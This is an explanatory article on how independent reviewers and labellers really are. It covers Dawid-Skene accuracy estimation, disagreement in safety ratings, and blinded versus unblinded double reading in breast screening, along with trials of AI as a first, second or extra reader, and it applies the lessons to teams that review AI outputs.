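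*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for the same total number of ratings, comparisons between two AI models could be more reproducible with as many as 100 ratings per item than with fewer ratings on more items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, also accounted for the fact that one person usually rates many items. They simulated two AI models by resampling real human ratings, and made one model worse by randomly changing 30% of its responses. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reveal the difference.

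Two of their datasets were DICES, in which 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and a large collection of social media comments that people rated for toxicity in batches of 20. In the table, *majority label* means comparing only the most common label for each item, and *label shares* means comparing the percentage of raters who chose each label.

| Dataset | What the test compares | Ratings needed | Best number per item |
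|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Majority label | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES | Label shares | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | Majority label | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Label shares | 1,000 | 20 |

Label shares needed fewer ratings in total but more per item. On DICES, 1,000 ratings at 100 per item were enough, which amounts to ten conversations. Copying that design would be risky because the simulation damaged the worse model's responses at random across all items, while a real model may fail only on certain subjects, such as medicines or self-harm. Ten conversations could easily include none of those subjects.

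The majority-label test also needed more ratings of toxic comments when the simulation kept each batch's raters together: 2,500, compared with 500 when it ignored batches. A strict rater is strict about all 20 comments in a batch, so 20 ratings from one person contain less information than 20 ratings from different people.

### The Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote counts careful and careless labellers equally, and it is hard to tell them apart without an answer key. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each labeller's accuracy from the labels alone, originally for errors in patients' records. With two possible labels, their method estimates each labeller's sensitivity and specificity, along with the prevalence of problems.

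1. For each item, take the share of labellers who flagged it as a first guess at the probability that it is a real problem.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were correct and calculate each labeller's error rates. A labeller's sensitivity is the sum of the probabilities for the items they flagged, divided by the sum for all the items they labelled. Specificity comes from the same calculation on passed items, using the probabilities that items are sound. Prevalence is the average probability over all items.
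3. Use the new error rates to recalculate each item's probability, so that accurate labellers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. It starts from the odds that any item is a problem, then multiplies those odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for each labeller who flagged the item and by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for each who passed it.

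Suppose prevalence is 10%, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. Ann has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, while Ben and Cat each have 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If only Ann flags an item, the odds are 1/9 × 18 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, or a probability of 33%. If Ben and Cat flag it and Ann passes it, the odds are 1/9 × 0.105 × 3 × 3 = 0.105, or a probability of about 10%. A majority vote would flag the second item and pass the first, although the first is over three times as likely to be a problem.

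The method works because accurate labellers tend to agree with one another more than careless ones do. It needs at least three labellers. With two, there are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence), but the four possible combinations of verdicts supply only three independent proportions. With three, there are seven unknowns and seven independent proportions. The method also has to assume that labellers are mostly right, because swapping "problem" and "sound" throughout would fit the data equally well.

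The method's most dangerous assumption is that labellers make errors independently of one another, given the true label. Suppose a panel consists of two copies of one AI reviewer and a person. The copies always agree, so the method can fit every verdict by estimating that they are never wrong and that the person made all the mistakes. Hard items cause a milder version of this problem, because each labeller's estimated error rates are the same for easy and hard items.

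Estimates of a labeller's reliability are also weak when data is scarce. If 1% of items contain a real problem, a labeller who has judged 200 items has seen about two, far too few to estimate the labeller's sensitivity. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which also estimates each judge's reliability, found that adding judges could make a ranking worse when the total number of comparisons was small and fixed, because each judge made fewer comparisons. More judges improved the ranking when there were plenty of comparisons.

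Planting items with known answers, which also helps to find shared misses, gives a direct check on the estimated error rates.

### Disagreement about values

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that every item has a true label, but whether an answer is offensive, or too risky to give to a teenager, depends partly on what people value. If a few labellers recognise a phrase as an insult to their community and the rest don't, the method will treat the few as inaccurate and give their labels less weight. A majority vote would also overrule them.

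The DICES project collected many ratings per conversation to study this kind of disagreement. The full collection has more than 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations. In the smaller part, which Pandita and colleagues used, the totals work out to 17 answers per rater for each conversation. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes its balanced mix of raters and its questions on harm, bias, misinformation, politics and safety policy violations.

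Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, modelled safety ratings from 252 people and found strong combined effects of ethnicity and gender on the ratings, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Random slips tend to cancel out when many people's ratings are averaged, so a lasting gap between large groups needs another explanation, which could be different values, different experience or different readings of the instructions. *DICES Dataset* (2023) acknowledges that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

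Asking the same people to rate some items again would help distinguish mistakes from real disagreement, because someone with a settled view should give the same answer twice. Asking for their reasons would help too. Raters will probably change their verdict when shown a sentence they overlooked, but probably not if they had already read it and judged it acceptable.

Adding raters can't settle a disagreement about values, because the result depends on who the raters are. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another consider an answer unsafe. A large panel drawn equally from both groups will call it unsafe by 55% to 45%. If three-quarters of the panel come from the second group, 42.5% will call it unsafe, and the answer will pass by majority vote. Making either panel larger makes its verdict more repeatable, but the two panels will still disagree.

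### Keeping the spread or choosing one label

Many datasets provide a single label per item, often the majority view of three to five people. Supporters of *perspectivism*, the view that datasets should preserve differences of opinion, object that this discards information. An answer that 51% of raters consider safe gets the same label as one that everybody considers safe, and a model trained on those labels cannot learn that the first is contested. Nobody can check afterwards whether the outvoted raters came mainly from one group.

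The main practical objection to collecting many labels per item is cost. *Who and What?* (2026), which supports perspectivism, concedes that this can be a problem for research groups with little money. It suggests studying existing data to find the kinds of items on which people's backgrounds affect their labels, then spending the budget on those items.

*Adjudication*, in which a qualified person studies an item and assigns one final label, can also be a good choice. A pharmacist with a reference book can judge whether a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a medicine more reliably than 100 lay raters can. Adjudication suits questions about a written policy too, because the adjudicator can cite the rule and others can challenge the reasoning. If the policy is vague, though, the adjudicator's own values may be recorded in the dataset as if they were facts.

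Developers can store every individual label alongside the adjudicated one at almost no extra cost once they have paid for the labels. They can then train a reward model on the individual choices and report in a safety evaluation that, for example, 30% of raters objected to an answer.

Several labels must be reduced to a single verdict when someone has to act on them. A filter must show an answer or withhold it, a developer must decide whether to release a model, and a test with a pass mark needs a rule for contested answers. The verdict does not have to follow the majority. An answer that 30% of raters consider unsafe would pass a majority vote, but the developer of an app for children might reasonably withhold anything that 20% object to.

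A developer could also withhold any answer that a majority of at least one group considers unsafe. This is the either-flags rule applied to groups instead of individuals. It protects minorities from being outvoted, but it withholds more answers with every group added. If four groups each object to a different 5% of answers, the filter will withhold 20%, including many that most people would have been happy to see.

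## What changes when a reviewer can see another reviewer's decision

Two reviewers can make the same mistake because an item is hard, or because one of them has seen the other's answer. Suppose the second reviewer of the 10,000 outputs copies the first reviewer's verdict on a random 30% of them and judges the rest independently. The second reviewer still catches 80% of the harmful outputs and passes 95% of the sound ones, so their own figures look normal. But the pair misses 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 8.8% of the harmful outputs instead of 4%. The formula for shared misses gives the same result for an error correlation of 0.3, because in this simple model the error correlation equals the share of verdicts copied.

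### Blinded and unblinded readers in England

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) looked for copying in the English screening records of 1,119,191 women. For 34% of them, the second reader worked blinded, which meant that the software showed the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. All disagreements went to arbitration. A statistical model that allowed for differences between readers and centres gave these chances that the second reader would recall a woman at her first screen:

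| First reader's decision | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Second readers who could see a recall were more likely to agree with it. They did not recall more of the women whom the first reader had passed (bottom row), which helps to rule out the explanation that they were more inclined to recall women in general.

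Seeing the first reader's decision matters because a recall that both readers support usually skips arbitration. In the raw figures, second readers who were blinded to that decision disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's recalls, and unblinded ones disagreed with 33.0%. If the unblinded readers had disagreed as often as the blinded ones, about 2,200 more women would have gone to arbitration. English arbitrators seem to uphold about a quarter of disputed recalls, so some 1,650 of those women might have avoided recall, or about 5% of everyone recalled after unblinded reading.

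The actual difference was close to that. After arbitration, the recall rate was 3.96% with blinding and 4.16% without it, a relative difference of 4.7%. However, first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%, a relative difference of 4.9%). First readers made their decisions before the second readers did, so the second reader's decision can't have influenced them.

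Of the 43 centres, 23 rarely or never used blinding, 14 nearly always did, and only six mixed the two. Comparing blinded with unblinded reading therefore mostly means comparing different centres, which may have differed in their readers' experience or in the women they served. Those differences could account for the whole gap in the raw recall rates. First readers may also behave differently when they know that a colleague will see their decision.

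Cooper and colleagues tried to separate these effects. In their model, blinding was associated with 13% lower odds of recall for a woman of average age who had been to screening before. The result was similar when they looked only at the six mixed centres, which makes it less likely that differences between centres explain the whole association. But blinding was not randomly assigned, and readers who choose to work blinded may differ from those who don't.

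The programme found 8.8 cancers per 1,000 women with blinding and 8.6 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is fairly strong evidence that readers influence one another, but weaker evidence that this affects patients in England.

### The Dutch comparison

A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite had a better design, because both groups came from the same programme, which switched between blinded and unblinded reading every month. The study covered 87,487 mammograms, and every disagreement led to a recall. The arbitration figures below come from the Dutch third-reader experiment described earlier, which also covered unblinded reading.

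| What happens to disagreements | Second reader | Recall rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lead to recall | Blinded | 3.3% | 83.1% |
| All lead to recall | Not blinded | 2.9% | 75.5% |
| Third reader decides | Blinded | 2.2% | 76.0% |
| Third reader decides | Not blinded | 2.3% | 72.7% |

Blinding raised the recall rate under the either-flags rule, but would have lowered it slightly with arbitration. Under either-flags, a second reader who copies a flag doesn't change the recall rate, because the first flag already brings the woman back for tests. Blinding can raise the rate only if a reader then flags women whom both would otherwise have passed. So unless the first readers also changed their behaviour, the unblinded Dutch second readers were holding back flags after seeing that a colleague had passed the mammogram. English second readers showed no sign of this, perhaps because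 an arbitrator would check any flag only they raised.

If either reader's flag had been enough for a recall, blinded reading would have found about 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 women than unblinded reading, with 4.4 more recalls. That is about five extra recalls per extra cancer, which is low compared with the second-reader studies. If arbitrators decided the same way in real practice, blinded reading with arbitration would have had about the same sensitivity as unblinded reading without arbitration, with about a quarter fewer recalls.

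Earlier European guidance recommended blinding, but the current guideline recommends it only for research. The European Commission assessed blinded and unblinded double reading together, so its estimate of 8% more cancers detected may be lower than the gain from two independent readers.

### Deference to senior colleagues

The first reader's status may matter as well as their verdict. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish screens in which the second reader started out blinded but could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Agreement (kappa) tended to be higher when the first reader was the more experienced one. Four of the ten readers the study could test also agreed to different degrees with the same colleagues depending on who read first, which would be odd if their judgments were independent.

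The records don't show which readers looked at the other reader's decision, so the influence of seeing it is inferred. The study found no link between a pair's agreement and its cancer detection or recall rate. But it had only 712 cancers for 81 pairs of readers, an average of fewer than nine per pair, so it could easily have missed a link.

A second reviewer's job is to find what the first one missed. Deferring to a senior colleague works against that, even though it may often be the right choice in a single case.

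### Telling the second reader who went first

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how second readers respond to a first opinion from an AI system. Four radiologists each acted as second reader for the same 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The radiologists saw boxes the first reader had drawn around suspicious areas, and could accept them, remove them or add their own. Their decision was final.

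For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the boxes came from a commercial AI system or from one of five other radiologists, and whether to tell the second reader the source. Every second reader saw the first opinion, so the study tested the effect of disclosing its source, not of hiding the opinion itself.

Second readers corrected a first-reader error in 19.1% of all readings when they knew the source and in 13.6% when they didn't. Both totals include readings with no error to correct. Counted by breast, the second readers corrected 213 of the 446 first-reader errors, or 48%. All the second readers had received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which would be more useful to a reader who knew which boxes were the AI's.

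Radiologists were also better at correcting the AI's mistakes than a colleague's. With the accuracy of the first opinion held equal, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this mainly to second readers overturning false alarms, and suggest that radiologists scrutinise AI opinions more closely.

Alternatively, the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. Second readers removed 63% of its false boxes around large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those around benign masses. A radiologist's false alarm may be harder for another radiologist to reject, because both have learned to worry about the same things.

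Final accuracy was nevertheless lower when the AI went first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did. The reason is mostly the number of errors that the second readers had to correct:

| First reader | Sensitivity alone | Specificity alone | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 84.5% | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6% | 71.5% | 85.2% | 79.5% |

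The AI raised false alarms on 28.5% of the cases without cancer. Second readers cut this to 20.5%, but they reached 16.4% when the first reader was a radiologist. They also added less than two percentage points of sensitivity after the AI and more than six after a radiologist. In 13 readings, they dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked. Arbitrators in a Swedish trial of an AI reader also gave its flags less weight than flags from human readers.

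The researchers had set the AI's threshold for drawing a box so that its sensitivity would match the radiologists'. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and more misses, so the result does not apply to AI first readers in general. The test also differed from normal screening, because more than a third of the women had cancer and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

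### Checking an AI's answer after seeing it

People who review AI outputs can't be blinded to the output, and an answer is already a kind of verdict on the question. This is a problem for *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people chose between two possible answers to questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

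In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each one, they made a guess, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then gave a final answer. A random half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, significantly below the 75% that the AI achieved alone. The two-sided arguments made no significant difference overall, but they helped when the AI was wrong, and people who read them moved less towards the AI's answer. This suggests that a reviewer should see the case against an answer as well as the case for it, although the researchers had not planned this part of the analysis.

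The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They recorded a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. A random half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written.

The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it were right 74% of the time. In both groups, online research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

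Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. People may have checked a few true statements in the AI's reasoning and taken them as support for its conclusion. But the questions GPT-4 got wrong may be ones where the evidence online is misleading, in which case even an unbiased person would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

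Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer therefore gave the participants no clear advantage, though the comparison group was small and not randomly assigned. Accuracy also varied far more within that group. Two of its members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

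The spread may be narrower among people who saw the AI's answers because many of them followed it. That would matter more for a panel than for a single reviewer. If three people are each right 73% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 82% of the time. If all three adopt the AI's answer, they are right 75% of the time, and adding more people who do the same doesn't improve that. Today's models are much more accurate than GPT-4 was, so following them leads to fewer errors on average, but a reviewer who follows the AI still can't catch its mistakes.

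### Separate verdicts first, exchange afterwards

Blinding also prevents reviewers from using what their colleagues notice, such as an invented quotation or a dose that is ten times too high. To keep the advantages of both blinding and sharing, each reviewer can record a verdict and reasons alone, then see the other's and have a chance to revise.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters when reviewers see an AI system's verdicts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each judged 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

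When the AI marked a finding as present, radiologists who saw its verdict from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided before seeing it. The AI marked a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%. Among radiologists who saw the verdict from the start, 48% reported a finding when confidence was just above that threshold and 20% when it was just below. Among those who decided first, the figures were 40% and 25%. The mark itself seems to have influenced the radiologists, since the AI's confidence was almost the same on both sides of the threshold.

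On the findings with the clearest right answers, radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). These differences are uncertain because there were few participants. Deciding first took no longer overall.

Deciding first protected the radiologists' independence, but they then changed only about 5% of the verdicts on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI's overall accuracy was 94% and theirs was about 90%, which implies that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of those disagreements, so seeing its decisions corrected few of their errors.

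An exchange may work better when it includes reasons, whereas the AI in that study gave only a mark and a confidence figure. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs, pointed out where the two disagreed and criticised each suggestion. Doctors who first worked through written cases alone scored 75%, then 82% after the exchange. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases and down in 12. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

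Doctors randomly assigned to see the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, as it seems to have been here, following it improves the average score. The AI alone scored 87%, so doctors using it did not clearly beat it in either order.

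The trial also showed that an AI reviewer can lose its independence. When the doctor went first, the AI received the doctor's answers before producing its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, that analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues call this anchoring. The remedy is to have the AI analyse the case in a separate session, and the same precaution makes sense when two AI systems exchange arguments.

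There is less evidence for two human reviewers. English centres that use blinded reading and settle disagreements by group discussion already follow this order, but research on consensus and arbitration has not established how much the discussion improves accuracy. A team that reviews AI outputs could measure this by keeping both the original and the revised verdicts and checking a sample against trusted answers. If reviewers abandon correct verdicts about as often as wrong ones, the discussion is increasing agreement without improving accuracy.

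## Trials and reader studies with AI as one of the reviewers

Breast screening programmes have used AI to set how many people read each mammogram, to replace the second reader, and to check the mammograms of women whom the readers decided not to recall. The results depend heavily on what happens when the AI flags something the readers didn't.

### AI decides how many people read

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describe what each score meant for the radiologists:

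| AI score | Radiologists who read the mammogram | AI marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

Radiologists also recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI had made an obvious mistake.

A score of 10 marks roughly the top tenth of mammograms. If two readers review each of those and one reader reviews each of the rest, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a reduction of 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports an actual reduction of 44%.

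Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the full results after two years of follow-up:

| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to check that AI support would not lead to more interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the margin the researchers had set in advance, but the data are still compatible with an increase of 18%. The difference in counts (82 interval cancers against 93) could easily be due to chance.

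The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but probably overstates the benefit. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so without AI, most of the extra 76 would probably have been found after the two years of follow-up, or never. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers in total, like the other group, its 82 interval cancers would have meant a sensitivity of 77%. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which fits both valuable early detection and overdiagnosis.

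MASAI can't separate the effect of changing the number of readers from the effect of marking suspicious areas, because one group of women got both and the comparison group got neither. Separating them would take two more groups, one with AI marks and ordinary double reading, and another in which the AI chose one or two readers but marked nothing.

Weak evidence suggests that the marks helped to find the extra cancers. The meta-analysis by Sossavi and colleagues includes two before-and-after studies in which radiologists were given AI marks but the number of readers stayed the same. Across the two studies, radiologists found 31% more cancers with the marks, although the confidence interval ran from 10% fewer to 91% more. In two simulations where the AI only removed low-scoring mammograms from the queue, detection fell slightly. It could not have risen, because every remaining mammogram kept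 its original human verdict.

Teams that review AI outputs can escalate in the same way, using an AI score to decide which outputs get a second human reviewer. But a radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial provides no evidence for releasing low-scoring outputs unread.

### AI replaces the second reader

Warren and colleagues tested replacing the second human reader with AI while people still arbitrated. They used past mammograms from 50,000 women at the two London centres described earlier, so they already knew who had developed cancer within 39 months. The AI system came from Google, which employs some of the researchers. It could not process the mammograms of 4,354 women, for example because of breast implants or missing views. Another 44 women had inadequate records, which left 45,602.

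For each woman, the researchers compared the two people who had originally read her mammogram with a pair made up of the first of those readers and the AI. Cases then went to arbitration under each centre's own rule, which covered only disagreements at one centre and every flagged case at the other.

Many earlier studies had guessed how arbitrators would respond to an AI reader. In this study, 22 qualified readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases, of which 3,449 had been read by two people and 5,283 by one person and the AI. The arbitrators looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then saw the first reader's notes with either the second reader's notes or the AI's boxes around suspicious areas. Only one of the 22 had used AI for this work before. Their training included a ten-minute video and 100 example cases showing the AI's decision and the true outcome.

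| After arbitration | Two people | One person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The study's standard for "no worse" was a shortfall of less than five percentage points. This is very loose for specificity, since the false-positive rate could rise from 3.5% to almost 8.5%. But the AI pair did far better than the standard required, with 95% confidence intervals from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better for sensitivity, and from no difference to 0.6 points better for specificity.

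Only the centre that limited arbitration to disagreements gained specificity, which rose from 96.4% to 97.0%. Cases that both readers flagged there went straight to recall. The published figures imply that the two human readers agreed on about 750 flags, while the first reader and the AI agreed on only about 360. Because the AI's false alarms differed from the first reader's, more of the first reader's false alarms went to arbitrators, who could dismiss them.

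### The AI's extra finds at arbitration

The pairs' final results were similar but differed greatly before arbitration. The table shows how many women with cancer each pair flagged and how many the arbitrators then recalled. The counts are calculated from the study's percentages.

| When the cancer came to light | Women | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
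|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 352 (100%) | 326 (92.6%) | 349 (99.1%) | 325 (92.3%) |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
| Total | 723 | 403 (55.7%) | 347 (48.0%) | 473 (65.4%) | 356 (49.2%) |

The top row is 100% by definition, because a cancer could count as found at the original screen only if the original readers had helped to find it. This gives the human pair an advantage, but the AI pair still flagged 70 more women with cancer, or 17% more. After arbitration, its lead fell to nine women, or less than 3%.

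*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the companion study, simulated the same replacement at five British services with 115,973 women. It reported a 17.7% rise in cancer detection without having people arbitrate the AI's flags. Warren and colleagues found almost the same rise before arbitration, but most of it disappeared once real arbitrators made the decisions, so figures from before arbitration can be misleading.

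Among the women the AI had flagged, the arbitrators overruled it for 93 who had cancer and for 2,307 of the 3,124 who did not. They avoided about 25 false alarms for every cancer they dismissed.

Arbitration looks worse when the AI's flags are separated by outcome. The first two totals below are estimates based on the share of women whose images had at least one AI mark.

| Women the AI flagged | Number | Overruled | Not overruled |
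|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | about 332 | 13 | 96% |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 | 24% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 26% |

The arbitrators rejected very few cancers that the original readers had found. But they were no more likely to uphold an AI flag on a cancer that was diagnosed later than one that was a false alarm. With only about 105 women in the later-diagnosed group, the study could have missed a small ability to tell the two apart, but the arbitrators clearly didn't have a large one.

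Distrust of AI explains only part of this, because the arbitrators also dismissed 30 of the 51 later cancers that the human pairs had flagged. A sign so faint that most readers miss it may not convince an arbitrator even when it is pointed out. Arbitrators of the same kind as the other readers can therefore dismiss the findings that a programme would add a different kind of reviewer to catch.

#### Why the arbitrators overruled correct flags

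In many cases the AI had flagged the right woman for the wrong reason. Specialists had recorded the cancer's true location for 84 of the 93 women:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One of several cancers | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

For the 36 women in the last row, the arbitrators were probably right to reject what they saw, although the AI gets credit for a catch. The same problem inflates the AI's sensitivity before arbitration. By itself, the AI flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers but marked the correct place in only 16%. A fair test counts a catch only if the reviewer identifies the actual problem. An AI reviewer that calls an answer harmful because of a harmless sentence shouldn't get credit when a different sentence is harmful.

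False marks may have distracted the arbitrators. The 93 women averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer and 0.12 among those without. The AI also showed no confidence scores, so a mark that barely passed its threshold looked the same as one it rated almost certain.

The arbitrators could also use earlier mammograms, which the AI could not. An abnormality that has looked the same for years is usually harmless, so comparing images helps arbitrators dismiss false alarms, but it may also lead them to dismiss a cancer that has barely changed. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the AI pair's arbitrated cases. The arbitrators reported that these images changed their decision for 66% of the women who had them. But the figure was 60% across all the AI pair's arbitrated cases with earlier images, so access to them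 can't be the whole explanation.

The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the AI's arbitrated cases. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcium deposits. The arbitrators always knew which opinion came from the AI, and the disclosure experiments suggest that this knowledge can affect how readers treat it.

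Warren and colleagues suggest showing confidence scores, letting the AI use earlier images, and telling readers how past AI flags turned out. They also mention sending cases with very high AI confidence straight to recall. The feedback on past flags would be easy to adapt to the review of AI outputs. A team could keep a list of overruled AI flags, investigate a sample thoroughly, and show the arbitrators the results. It could also let arbitrators gather new evidence, for instance by running code in which the AI has flagged a bug.

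### Less reading and more arbitration

Replacing the second reader moves some of the work to arbitrators. Warren and colleagues counted the following for the 45,602 women whose mammograms the AI could process:

| | Two people | One person and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual readings by people | 91,204 | 45,602 | −50% |
| Arbitrations, all flagged cases | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |
| Arbitrations, disagreements only | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
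| Arbitrations, both centres | 3,449 | 5,283 | +53% |

The saving in individual readings falls to 46% if the count includes the women whose mammograms the AI couldn't process, because those mammograms still need two human readers.

The study estimates a 40% saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading. Applying that assumption to the counts above gives about 34%, or 31% with the unprocessed mammograms included. These lower figures are close to the 32.1% overall saving in reading time in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which also reports 46.4% fewer individual readings and 60.3% more arbitration readings.

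Using AI as a reader may not save time for the staff who are in short supply. At some British services, radiographers do individual readings but not arbitration, so an AI reader could reduce their work while adding to the arbitrators' work. Teams reviewing AI outputs will face the same problem if they replace a general reviewer with AI and send the extra disagreements to a small group of experts.

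### AI as an extra reader after people have decided

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study, which added AI to human double reading for 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the case again with the AI's marks.

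The AI sent the cases of 1,345 women, 12.4% of the total, to human readers. They recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. Ordinary double reading had found 106 cancers, so the additional 11 increased detection by 10.4%. Seven of the 11 were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade DCIS.

Finding each extra cancer took five recalls and about 122 reviews, nearly 90% of which lasted a minute or less. In Coolen and colleagues' Dutch study, a human second reader needed 7.5 extra recalls and about 1,200 readings to find one more cancer. The comparison is rough, because the Dutch readers were looking for cancers that one person had missed, while the Scottish panels were looking for cancers that a whole programme had missed. Still, it shows how much effort reviewers can save by looking again at only a selected eighth of the cases.

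Four of the 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration, so a human reader had probably flagged them and been overruled. The AI's support may have changed the outcome, but so may the use of a panel instead of one arbitrator. The senior readers also had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes, so they may have recalled some women whose cancers the London arbitrators would have dismissed.

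The panels still dismissed 1,290 of the AI's flags. In 54% of these cases they saw no notable change from earlier images, and in 30% the marked area looked benign. GEMINI gives a reliable count of the AI's confirmed extra detections, but the number of mistaken dismissals is unknown because follow-up for interval cancers is not yet available.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated ways to save work. In one simulation, AI replaced the second reader only when both the AI and the first reader passed a mammogram. This would have cut human readings by 37% without losing any of the 106 cancers, though the result is compatible with a true loss of up to about 3%. Adding the live check of the AI's remaining flags would have kept the 11 extra cancers and left the recall rate almost unchanged. The saving would then have been 31% if one person reviewed each of those flags, 25% with two people and 19%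 with three. The actual panels had two or three members, so 25% and 19% are more realistic.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, had results for two people, for one person with AI, and for two people with AI. Disagreements went to the usual human discussion. Sossavi and colleagues give these figures in their meta-analysis:

| Readers | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
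|---|---|---|
| Two people | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One person and AI | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two people and AI | 4.84 | 3.1% |

In this programme, adding AI to two human readers led to about five extra recalls for each extra cancer found, while adding a second human reader to one reader and AI led to around 20.

### The EDITH trial

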